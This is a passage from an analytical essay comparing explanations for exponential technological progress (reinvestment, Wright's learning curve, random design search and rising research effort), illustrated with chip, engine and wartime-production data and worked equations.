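k = (A/d) · K.

Here K is the growth rate of the pool, and d is the number of components that a change to one component affects, including that component itself. A describes how strongly performance depends on the size of the design. A chip's computations per second per unit of volume vary with the inverse cube of its feature size, so A is 3, and features 10% smaller give 37% more computation. An engine's power per litre rises at most in proportion to its size, so A is at most 1. The difference in A accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of about two would require a change to an engine to affect twice as many components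 as a change to a chip. The comparison is rough, since the measured rates are for power per kilogram and transistors per chip, but it indicates that a sixfold gap does not require an extraordinary difference in design.

Vepstas's explanation is closer to a difference in the share reinvested. Engineers use almost every improvement in a processor to make it faster, while carmakers divide their efforts among quietness, comfort, fuel use, safety and much else, so the car improves dramatically as a whole but not on any single measure. This could also apply to engines, since most buyers want more than a high power-to-weight ratio. But aircraft builders care a great deal about weight, and the power-to-weight ratio of aircraft piston engines still rose by only a little over 4% a year from the OX-5 to the R-3350. That is no faster than for engines in general, which suggests that a lower yield explains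 more of the gap than a lower share does. This is only one comparison, though, and airlines also wanted reliable and economical engines.

The model implies more than a straight line. If the yield is constant, the growth rate is proportional to the share reinvested. Halving the share for processors would lengthen their doubling time from 1.9 years to 3.8. If people stopped reinvesting, performance would stay where it was. A technology that fell 10% behind its old path would remain 10% behind, like a savings account after a withdrawal. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil claims that the economy "snaps back" to its earlier path after every recession, including the Great Depression. If technologies recover this way, their interest rate can't be constant, since catching up requires a period of faster growth.

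The histories of engines and chips test these implications only weakly. Piston engines leveled off after manufacturers had moved their engineers to jets, as the model would predict, but the design was also nearing its limits. Chipmakers, however, were still investing heavily when clock frequency leveled off, so the yield for that metric must have collapsed, which a model with a constant yield does not allow.

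Energy efficiency in computing is an intermediate case. When progress slowed around 2000, the interest rate fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The industry may have reinvested less in efficiency, or gained less from what it reinvested. If both s and y are free to change, the model can fit any history. Its predictions are meaningful only when researchers measure the share independently of the growth it is supposed to explain.

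Singh and colleagues conclude that steady long-term improvement in a technology is independent of "effort" variables such as the total number of patents. If patent counts were a good measure of reinvestment, this would contradict the model's prediction that the growth rate follows the share reinvested. But patent counts are an unreliable measure, so the finding is a reason to doubt the model, not a refutation of it.

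### Steady gains without reinvestment

A more serious difficulty is that the same curve can arise without any reinvestment. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, imagines a constant number of people who work at a steady pace without help from computers. They add the same amount to knowledge W every year, and each addition multiplies computer speed V by the same factor. With suitable units,

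dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(W), so V = exp(t).

Moravec calls the result "a regular Moore's law". His examples are innovations that work independently of one another. A better algorithm might need half as many steps, a better processor layout might get twice as much computation from the same number of logic gates, and a better type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as fast, without the researchers ever using the faster computer.

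Vepstas reaches a similar conclusion from many small improvements. Seven independent gains of 5% multiply to 41%, and a gain of 41% a year is a doubling about every two years. To sustain that rate, engineers have to find seven more gains each year, each worth 5% of the new level. Vepstas describes one of the improvements, the growth in chip size, as more or less linear, which is not enough. If each of seven factors rises every year by 5% of its original value, their product grows by 41% in the first year but by only 19% in the twenty-first. Multiplying many small improvements therefore explains why total progress is faster than progress in any one part, but it doesn't explain why growth would stay exponential.

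Moravec thought his own assumption too optimistic. New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or reduces its benefit, so the gains do not simply multiply. Searching a growing body of knowledge may also take more and more computation.

If gains multiply and people also reinvest them, growth is faster than exponential. Moravec considers a case in which computers do all the research, so that dW/dt = V = exp(W). Speed then becomes infinite at a finite date. Yudkowsky gets the same equation by imagining that Intel's researchers are themselves software running on Intel's chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third takes 4.5, and the infinite series of doublings ends within three years. Yudkowsky says the scenario is unrealistic and that physical limits would stop it. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the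 discussion that the scenario left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

Reinvestment and multiplying gains can therefore each account for a steady exponential, but if both operate at full strength, progress is faster than exponential unless something else slows it down. Moravec gets his exponential by leaving out the feedback. Kurzweil includes the feedback but assumes that knowledge adds to computing power instead of multiplying it, though he admits in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that innovations generally do multiply one another's effects.

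A longer or more precise record of performance would not show which account is right, because dQ/dt = iQ describes the curve in both cases. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the data fit equally well whether chips improve with time or with the hours researchers spend thinking, since people have always thought at about the same speed.

Separating the explanations would require changing what goes back into research while keeping everything else the same. Yudkowsky describes such a thought experiment, in which Intel's engineers receive computers from ten years in the future in sealed boxes, so that they get the speed without the ideas behind it. He guesses that the doubling time would fall from 18 months to about 17. If he is right, faster computers contributed little to the growth of computing power in that period, and most of the growth came from the engineers' own work. Chip sales may still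 have been essential, because they paid for the engineers' salaries and the factories.

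## The case for learning through production and design search

Besides funding research, chip sales may improve chips more directly by giving companies more practice at making them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that as a factory built more aeroplanes of the same model, the cost of building each one fell in a regular way. Economists and engineers have studied this kind of learning ever since, and some have tried to explain it as a search for better designs.

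### Wright's law

Wright's law is the finding that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. As a formula,

c = B · x^(−w),

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the number of units made so far, B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* gives 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. The 200th aeroplane then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much.

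The simplest explanation is that people improve with practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) that psychologists have found similar curves for individual tasks such as rolling cigars and reading inverted text. In those experiments, practice clearly caused the improvement.

Researchers have since applied the formula to whole industries, where much more changes than workers' skill. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) reports that launch costs per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload sent to space, or about 21% per doubling. That figure includes the effects of new rockets and new competitors. Some economists therefore treat cumulative production as a rough measure of all the effort put into a technology, including design work and investment in machinery.

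Wright's law relates cost to total production, not to time. Suppose a factory makes 100 engines every year and w is 0.32. Between the end of the first year and the end of the second, total production doubles and the cost falls by 20%. The next three 20% reductions take two, four and eight years. Improvement slows when annual production is constant, so under Wright's law cost falls exponentially over time only if annual production grows.

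### Why Wright's law can look like an exponential in time

In 1979 Devendra Sahal worked out what happens when production grows exponentially. Let cumulative production be x = A · exp(gt), where g is its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = B · A^(−w) · exp(−wgt).

Cost falls exponentially at the rate m = wg. Plotting the logarithm of cost against either time or the logarithm of cumulative production gives a straight line.

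For example, let g be 0.20, so that production grows by about 22% a year, and let w be 0.32. Then m is 0.064, and the cost falls by about 6.2% a year and halves roughly every 11 years. After 30 years, cumulative production is about 400 times as high and the cost is about a seventh of what it was. Both formulas fit this history perfectly.

Wright's law and the exponential would predict different costs if annual production stopped growing. At g = 0.20, cumulative production equals five years' output at the current rate, so it would double in the next five years, again in the following ten, and again in the following twenty. After those 35 years, Wright's law predicts a cost 51% of what it was when production leveled off, while the old exponential predicts 11%.

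Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, estimated w for three technologies. The table uses their figures, which are continuous annual rates.

| Technology | w | Growth of production | w × growth | Measured fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1960–1999 | 0.62 | 39.1% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Electricity, 1903–2000 | 0.35 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Motor vehicles, 1906–2000 | 0.20 | 13.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

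Computer prices fell about eleven times as fast as car prices. Going by these estimates, this was partly because w was about three times as high for computers and partly because their production grew about three times as fast. (For electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau used annual output instead of cumulative production.)

The price and quantity figures for computers and cars are not fully independent, because Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated the quantity sold by dividing the value of sales by their quality-adjusted price index. If the index falls too fast, the calculated quantity rises too fast, so errors in the index can create part of the relationship between price and production.

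### Comparing the formulas

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made a much broader comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost per unit and tested six formulas from earlier research.

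| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

"Moore" here means an exponential fall in cost over time in any technology. Goddard's formula represents economies of scale, the savings a producer makes by producing more in a given year, regardless of past experience.

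Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They chose past dates, fitted each formula to the data available by then, and compared its predictions with the costs that followed, which gave them 37,745 errors to analyse. Wright's formula did best, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's was worse over short periods, while Moore's and especially the Sinclair formula were worse over long ones. They dropped Nordhaus's formula from the comparison because, although it fitted past data well, its errors on later data were large and erratic.

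The differences among the remaining five formulas were small. To compare them, Nagy and colleagues took the square root of the logarithmic error. On this scale, the formulas' errors started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. Even if one formula had the lowest of both values and another had the highest, their typical errors after 20 years would be factors of about 2.6 and 3.7. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

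In the test, Wright's formula also had the advantage of using actual production from later years, which a forecaster would have to predict. Moore's formula needed only the date. The narrow win for Wright's formula is therefore weak evidence that experience causes progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds that the two formulas usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

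Sahal's result explains the near tie. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases, although the fit was poor for some technologies. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured values of w agreed closely with m/g, the value that Sahal's formula implies. Production rarely fell much in their data, so the data included few of the technologies that could best have distinguished the formulas.

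Satellites come closer to such a case. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) fitted both formulas to the working lives of satellites. The number of satellites reaching the end of their lives each year rose quickly and then leveled off, and the two fitted curves give different forecasts. But the data are a poor test of learning. Berleant and colleagues dated each satellite by the end of its life, and no satellite that failed in 1965 could have lasted ten years. Lifespans would therefore have seemed to rise in the early decades even if engineers had learned nothing.

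### Separating experience from time

The economist William Nordhaus has argued that there is a basic statistical problem in separating learning from progress that comes from elsewhere. Let h be the yearly fall in cost that would happen without any experience, for example because of advances in other industries. The total rate is then

m = h + wg.

In the worked example, m is 0.064 and g is 0.20. If experience accounts for everything, w is 0.32 and h is zero. If it accounts for half, w is 0.16 and h is 0.032, and if it accounts for nothing, w is zero and h is 0.064. All three combinations fit the data equally well as long as production grows at a constant rate.

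Jovanovic and Rousseau's estimates illustrate the problem. When they added a separate time trend, their w for electricity rose from 0.35 to 0.745. For computers, the time trend was statistically significant but w no longer was, so there was no clear evidence of an effect of experience. Nordhaus's own formula, which includes both time and production, probably forecast badly for the same reason.

Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose that outside research lowers a price by 5% a year, and that every 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%. Sales then grow by 10% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives a w of 0.5, even though experience contributed nothing to the fall in price. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computer prices fell before output grew, as one would expect if lower prices were driving sales.

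The sample is also a problem. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, Nordhaus warns that technologies that fail in the market are missing from the data. A product whose cost did not fall as production grew might well have disappeared before anyone had ten years of figures for it.

American military production in the Second World War is a better test. The armed forces ordered tanks and aircraft because they needed them at the front, so demand depended much less on price than it does in peacetime. Production also rose very quickly, leveled off and then fell, so it did not follow a smooth exponential. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor hours per car continued to fall.

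Lafond and colleagues combined three sets of wartime records: 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build ships, aircraft and vehicles; overall cost declines for more than 500 military products; and price indices for ten categories of contracts. They also estimated how much experience manufacturers had before each series began. They attribute about half of the average fall in cost to growing experience with a product and about half to a time trend common to all products. The later journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two contributions as roughly similar.

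This is fairly strong evidence that raising production can lower costs, and that Wright's law overstates the effect when researchers fit it to ordinary peacetime data. If the same split applied to the worked example, the true w would be 0.16. Doubling g from 0.20 to 0.40 would then raise the yearly fall in cost from 6.4% to 9.6%, rather than to 12.8%.

The half credited to experience includes workers' practice and anything else that grew along with production of a particular product, such as research or new machinery. Peter Thompson's later study of the Liberty cargo ships found that additional machinery and equipment explained most of the gain in output per worker, and that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning. The effect of experience that spread from one product to another may instead appear in the time trend. Lafond and colleagues also stress that products differed greatly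 in how much they responded to experience. The even split might not hold over decades of peacetime development, when engineers have time to replace one kind of machine with another.

Some technologies improve before anyone sells them. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied such cases in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015). Lafond and colleagues cite their work as evidence that progress in this early period does not come mostly from experience in production. Researchers may still learn by trial and error when they build and test prototypes, but they do so in a laboratory and without growing sales.

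Research and production can also be hard to separate after sales begin. Lafond and colleagues describe Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's study of a chemical company, where cost followed production experience most closely for products on which the company had carried out specific research projects. The researchers' explanation was that past production affects how much a company can expect to gain from research. Saving a dollar per unit is worth a million dollars a year to a firm that makes a million units, but is hardly worth pursuing for a firm that makes a thousand. High production may therefore lower costs by making research more profitable.

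### Random search

If practice, machinery and research can all produce the same curve, the reason may be that they all involve trying changes and keeping the ones that work. In 1986 J. F. Muth showed that even blind trial and error can produce Wright's law.

Suppose that a part has a cost between 0 and 1, and that every new design has a random cost in this range, with all values equally likely. The engineer adopts a new design only if it is cheaper than the current one. If the current cost is c, the chance that the next design is cheaper is also c, and the cheaper designs cost c/2 on average. The expected improvement per attempt is therefore c × c/2, which gives

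dc/dt = −c²/2,

where t is the number of attempts. The solution falls in proportion to 1/t once t is large. The exact average is 1/(1 + t), so the cost is about a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

Each success halves the cost on average, so cost falls exponentially with the number of successes. But successes become rarer as the design improves. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, while at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. The engineer therefore has to make ten times as many attempts for every tenfold reduction in cost.

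In Muth's model, cost halves with every doubling of the number of attempts, but real costs typically fall by only about 20% with every doubling of production. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, James McNerney and his colleagues obtain a slower decline by dividing the technology into linked parts. In their model, changing one part also changes the costs of the parts linked to it, so each attempt gives new random costs to a group of d parts. The engineer accepts the change only if the group's total cost falls.

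A large group is harder to improve, because several random costs must be low at the same time. If the cost of the group halves, the chance that the next attempt will succeed falls by a factor of 2^d. For a group of three, success becomes eight times rarer. The expected improvement per attempt is proportional to c^(d+1), and cost eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/d). More generally,

w = 1/(γd),

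where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and equals 1 when all costs are equally likely. If γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts lowers cost by 50% when d is 1, by 21% when d is 3, and by 7% when d is 10. The total number of parts affects how long the design takes to settle into this pattern, but not the eventual value of w.

In real designs, some parts have more links than others. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it. The part whose easiest route to improvement is the hardest eventually limits how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven parts. When four parts were equally slow to improve, the total cost fell smoothly. When a single part was the bottleneck, the cost stayed nearly the same for long periods and then dropped sharply. This could explain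 why some technologies improve more steadily than others, even when their average rates are similar.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the model. Engineers start from the current design and use what they know about it, whereas the model has them choose designs at random from the same range every time. If each attempt had the same chance of producing a given percentage improvement, however good the current design was, cost would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. A constant number of attempts a year would then be enough for steady exponential improvement, as in Moravec's example of researchers who work at a constant pace. Search leads to Wright's law only if improvements become harder to find as the design gets better.

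The formula for w is also hard to test because nobody can easily measure γ. Engineers can count the links between parts, but the count can depend on whether they treat an electrical system as one part or as hundreds. The number of attempts is uncertain too, and researchers have used production, investment, research spending and time as substitutes for it.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

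The search model gives a reason why technologies improve at different rates. If γ is 1 and the number of attempts grows as exp(Kt), cost falls at the rate K/d. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee build on this result. They replace the growth in attempts with the growth of the shared pool of ideas in their model and multiply by A, the effect of a design's size on performance, to get k = (A/d) · K.

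Basnet and Magee want to explain measured rates of 3% to 65% a year. Since K is the same for every technology, A/d would have to vary by a factor of about 22. If A ranged from 1 to 3, d would have to vary about sevenfold.

The engineer Daniel Whitney has described why d might be much higher for some machines than for others. Chip designers can give neighbouring components very different electrical impedances, so that one component hardly affects the next. In a machine that carries a lot of power, engineers have to match the impedances to avoid losing power, which ties the components together. They also have to control the side effects of high power, such as heat. And when weight or space is limited, one part often has to do several jobs, so changing it affects all of them. These difficulties are especially relevant to aircraft engines, which have to deliver a lot of power at low weight.

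Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies with more interactions improve more slowly. Counting interactions directly would have required detailed interviews with engineers about each machine, so they looked for signs of them in patents. Two researchers read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar panels and CT scanners. They noted words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tended to appear in descriptions of conflicts or side effects. After checking 30 candidate words on another 430 patents, they kept six and counted them in the patents of 27 technologies.

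The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. This supports the claim that interactions slow progress, but the word count accounts for only about 31% of the variation in rates. The count is also imprecise, because a word like "problem" can refer to a conflict between two components or to the slowness of CT scanning. Patent writers in some industries may also use such words more often than those in others, for reasons unrelated to design. The test provides no evidence about A or about whether all technologies draw on ideas that grow at the same rate.

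Singh and colleagues also used patents, but predicted each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. The predictions range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatments that target hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for managing networks of client and server computers. Most of the fastest technologies involve software, whose performance has rarely been measured over long periods. The number of patents in a technology has little to do with its predicted rate. A central position may reflect how much a technology exchanges ideas with others.

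These predictions help identify technologies that probably improve quickly, but they explain the differences less directly than the design model does. A central position in the network might cause fast improvement, or inventors might cite a technology more because it is improving fast. The highest estimate is also more than three times the highest measured rate, 65%, so researchers cannot use the 30 measured technologies to check whether the statistical relationship holds at such high rates.

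Even with these problems, the explanations based on production and design account for differences in improvement rates better than the reinvestment model does. The equation dQ/dt = iQ needs a separate interest rate for every technology and does not explain why the rates differ. Wright's law treats the rate of improvement as the product of w and the growth rate of production, and the search model relates w to how a machine's parts affect one another. Engineers can examine these interactions without knowing how fast the machine has improved, so in principle they could predict how fast it will improve relative to others before they have a long record of its performance.

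### Why production keeps growing

Wright's law does less well at explaining why improvement is exponential. Under the law, cost falls exponentially if production grows exponentially, but the law doesn't explain why production grows that way. Similarly, the search model doesn't explain why the number of attempts would grow exponentially. If γ is 1 and d is 3, attempts must grow by about 21% a year for cost to keep falling at the rate in the worked example.

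Falling prices can supply part of the growth by attracting customers. Suppose that rising incomes and new uses would increase sales at a rate of 5% a year even at a constant price, and that every 1% fall in price adds 1.5%. With a w of 0.32, the growth rate of sales satisfies

g = 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.32 × g,

so g is about 0.096. Learning nearly doubles the growth of sales, and the price falls by about 3% a year. This is a form of reinvestment, since each improvement brings in the customers who make the next one possible. But if the outside growth of 5% stops, the only steady solution is g = 0. The feedback amplifies growth from elsewhere without being able to sustain an exponential by itself. It could do so only if demand or learning were much stronger.

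Jovanovic and Rousseau reach a similar result for a whole economy. In their model, producers of machines learn from everything they have made, and cheaper machines lead people to invest in more of them. But the economy's long-run growth is still proportional to the growth of the labour force. Their best-fitting version implied long-run productivity growth of 7.6% a year, far more than the American economy has averaged since they published it, so there is little reason to trust its numbers. The dependence on labour, however, comes from the model's structure, not from those numbers. If the labour force stopped growing, people would still gain experience, but machine prices would fall by a smaller percentage each year.

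## The case for growing research effort with falling returns

Growth in Jovanovic and Rousseau's model depends on a growing labour force, and economists have long argued about whether growth also depends on a growing number of researchers. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers raises productivity by a constant percentage a year, and more researchers make it grow faster. Romer saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. But the United States greatly increased its spending on research, and its economy kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had for two centuries. Charles Jones drew attention to this mismatch in 1995. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the same mismatch appears in individual industries, products and firms.

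### Counting research effort

For each case, Bloom and colleagues compare how fast performance grows with how much research effort goes into it. They usually measure research effort as R&D spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a company spends $1 billion on research and such a worker earns $100,000 a year, its research effort is 10,000, the number of these workers it could have hired with the money. The company may employ fewer researchers than that, since it also has to buy equipment. Without dividing by the wage, a laboratory that kept the same staff would appear to increase its research effort whenever salaries rose.

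Research productivity is the growth rate of performance divided by research effort. If 10,000 researchers once achieved growth of 35% a year and 180,000 now achieve the same growth, research productivity has fallen 18-fold.

This is roughly what happened with computer chips. The number of components that fit in a given area doubled about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year (an annual gain of about 41%). Bloom and colleagues estimate that this doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over the 43 years of their data, from 1971 to 2014, is a continuous growth rate of (ln 18) / 43, or about 6.7% a year.

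Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine, with some exceptions. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed rose about 23-fold, while corn yields grew no faster than before. If the count also includes research on protecting crops from pests and weeds, effort rose only about fivefold, but research productivity still fell. For cotton, research productivity rose slightly under the wider count. In the drug industry, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and new drug approvals per unit of effort fell by about four-fifths. In cancer research, where they measured output in years of life saved, research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Improvements can therefore become easier to find for a while before they become harder to find.

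### The research-effort equation

Let A be the performance metric and S the research effort in a given year. Bloom and colleagues' argument fits a simple equation for the growth rate of A:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0.2, a technology that is 32 times as good needs twice as much research input, S^λ, for the same percentage gain.

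When β is zero and effort is constant, the right-hand side is a constant, and the equation becomes dA/dt = iA. This is the reinvestment model, with i = c · S^λ. When β is above zero, the growth rate stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. If effort grows at the rate g_S and performance at the rate g_A, this means that λ · g_S = β · g_A, so

g_A = (λ/β) · g_S = r · g_S.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns parameter, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (After a long period of exponential growth, cumulative effort and yearly effort grow at the same rate, so either will do.) Economists have also estimated r for AI software. For chips,

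r = 0.35 / 0.067 ≈ 5.2.

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about 4 times and density doubled almost 22 times.

For corn, r is much lower. With yields rising at about 2% a year, the 23-fold rise in effort over 40 years implies an r of about a quarter, and the fivefold rise implies about a half. Yet research productivity fell at a broadly similar pace for corn and chips. When performance grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, however much the technology improves. An 18-fold fall is therefore a poor measure of how hard a technology is to improve unless we also know how much it improved.

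In an online discussion of diminishing returns to research, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, remarked that chip output and research investment had both grown exponentially, but investment much more slowly. At 35% a year, chip density rose about 3.4-million-fold in 43 years, against an 18-fold rise in effort. The number of components each researcher added to a given area of chip in a year therefore rose about 190,000-fold. Christiano considered it nearly as natural for a fixed amount of extra effort to double efficiency as for twice the effort to give twice the output.

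Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a related objection to Bloom and colleagues, asking why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. For many purposes it need not be. Whether chip research was worth the money, for example, depends on the value of the additional computing, which could have risen even as percentage gains became more expensive. But percentage growth is the right benchmark for explaining a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which shows the same percentage gain arriving every year. The chip data indicate that it took more and more people to produce that gain.

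### What constant effort would have achieved

If the yield on knowledge were constant, as Koh and Magee's account implies, and twice the effort brought twice the progress, the number of researchers working in 1971 would have been enough to keep density growing at 35% a year. An 18-fold rise in effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, and by 2014 density would have been doubling every 40 days.

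In the research-effort equation, constant effort gives a slowing trend. With S fixed and an initial growth rate of g₀, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β),

and the growth rate at time t is g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t). For chips, suppose that λ is 1, so that β is 1/5.2, or about 0.19. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have been growing by only about 9% a year in 2014, and it would have risen about 1,200-fold since 1971 instead of 3.4-million-fold. Chips would still have improved enormously, but their path on a logarithmic plot would have bent visibly.

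These figures depend on λ, which cannot be determined from the chip data because effort and performance both grew steadily, and steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.5, β is about 0.1, and density would still have been growing by about 14% a year in 2014 if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. As λ approaches zero, so must β, and the constant-yield model fits the data again. But chipmakers would then have multiplied their research effort by 18 for no technical gain.

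Companies might do something like this if each has to run more and more research just to keep its customers. Rival chipmakers solve many of the same problems in secret, so a λ well below 1 is plausible. A λ of zero is much less plausible, because somebody had to develop new machines, materials and designs for each generation of chips. The chip record is therefore strong evidence against a constant yield on knowledge, although the size of the fall in yield remains uncertain.

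### Reinvestment at a falling yield

A supporter of the reinvestment model can reply that chip sales paid for the additional researchers, as in the money version of the model. Each researcher achieved a smaller percentage gain than before, but the industry could afford to hire more of them. If a skilled worker's pay rose 5% a year, for example, research spending had to rise about 12% a year for research effort to grow 6.7%. If a constant share of sales went to research, sales also had to rise about 12% a year.

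Suppose that research effort rises with performance as A^φ. Putting this into the research-effort equation gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = C · A^(φλ − β),

where C is a new constant. There are then three possibilities:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| φλ is greater than β | The growth rate rises as performance improves |
| φλ equals β | The growth rate is constant |
| φλ is less than β | The growth rate falls as performance improves |

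For chips, φ is 0.067/0.35, or about 0.19. If λ is 1, φλ equals the value of β calculated from the same figures, so the condition for constant growth holds. This agreement isn't evidence for the model, because the calculation of β assumed steady growth, which requires φλ to equal β.

The balance between φλ and β also has to be quite exact. If φλ exceeded β by only 0.05, the growth rate would more than double over a 3.4-million-fold improvement, and if it fell short by 0.05, the growth rate would drop by more than half. The value of φ depends on how customers respond to better chips and how much of their money companies spend on research, while β depends on the physics and engineering of making components smaller. There is no obvious reason why φλ should equal β, and the trend line alone does not explain it.

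Chipmakers' use of Moore's Law as a target could explain the match. If a company decides that density must double every two years, it hires however many researchers that requires. Effort then rises as A^(β/λ), which makes φλ equal to β automatically. Companies can do this only while sales cover the cost, and the explanation doesn't account for exponential trends in industries without a shared timetable.

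Growth in effort from outside the industry is another possible explanation. A growing population, richer governments and new uses for computing can all pay for more research, whether or not chips have just improved. Let n be the growth in effort from such sources, so that effort grows in total at the rate n + φ · g_A. Steady growth then requires

g_A = λn / (β − φλ).

If λ is 1, β is 0.19 and φ is 0.1, outside growth of about 3.2% a year is enough for density to grow 35% a year. Here too, sales pay for part of the increase in research, but φλ now only has to be smaller than β rather than equal to it.

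Growth of this kind also corrects itself. Progress slows when density gets ahead of its trend, because further improvements become harder faster than effort grows, and speeds up when density falls behind. When all the growth in effort comes from outside, at 6.7% a year, a small deviation of density's growth rate from 35% halves in about ten years. This correction, which a constant interest rate does not provide, would help explain why trends continue through wars, recessions and changes in design.

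The research-effort model thus explains a steady trend better than reinvestment alone, but it has to assume that effort grows exponentially. Any theory of steady exponential growth needs an equation of the form dX/dt = constant · X. In the reinvestment model X is the technology, while here it is research effort, or the population and economy that supply it. The assumption is reasonable for the past, because populations and economies have grown roughly exponentially for long periods, but it means that part of the explanation has to come from economics rather than engineering.

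*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that people with different views about returns on reinvestment should write down their curves and state which historical observations would falsify them. For any substantial value of λ, the chip data contradict the model in which knowledge is reinvested at a constant yield. The model with a falling yield is harder to test. Researchers would have to estimate φ from sales and research budgets, and λ and β from cases in which effort changed abruptly, instead of estimating all three from one smooth trend.

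### How firm the chip estimate is

The estimate of an 18-fold rise depends on which companies and spending one counts. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), which discusses an early draft by Bloom and colleagues, gives a 25-fold rise since 1970. Using that figure would lower r only from 5.2 to about 4.8, because r depends on the logarithm of the increase. Even if the true rise between 1971 and 2014 was half the published figure, r would be about 6.8, and if it was twice the published figure, r would be about 4.2.

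Research outside the chip industry is harder to account for. Chips benefited from work in physics, chemistry, optics and software, much of which does not appear in the budgets of chipmakers and their suppliers. Leaving it out does not change the estimate of r if it grew at the same rate as the research that Bloom and colleagues counted. If outside research was as large as the industry's own effort in 1971 and then stayed constant, total effort rose only 9.5-fold and r is about 6.7. If it started at that same level but rose 50-fold, total effort rose 34-fold and r is about 4.3. In both cases, effort grew a great deal while the growth rate of density stayed the same.

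For engines, the same problem could be more serious, because engine makers' research budgets would not include work on better petrol. A value of r calculated from those budgets could be far too high for the years when fuel was improving and far too low afterwards.

The results also depend on the choice of output. If researchers measured the length of a component instead of the number that fit in an area, the growth rate and r would both be half as large. Research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, because length also improved at a steady rate. Measured by clock frequency, research productivity fell almost to zero, because research effort kept growing after clock frequency had leveled off. Buyers wanted faster computers, not smaller components for their own sake, so density may overstate what the later research achieved. But researchers also worked on energy use and on running several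 processors together, which density doesn't measure.

### Whether ideas are the problem

Bloom and colleagues show that a given percentage gain requires more effort than it used to, and they conclude from this that ideas are getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that researchers may have used up the easy ideas, or may have to learn more before they can add anything new. But it argues that one should rule out other explanations before concluding anything about ideas themselves. For example, if funders make scientists spend more of their time on applications and reports, research productivity will fall even if there are as many good ideas to find as ever.

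Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticise the economy-wide evidence for measuring innovation by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. They consider it a bad measure because it can change for reasons unrelated to new ideas, such as a recession that leaves factories idle. This is a good reason to rely less on the economy-wide figures, but it doesn't affect the result for chips, where the measure of output is a physical count.

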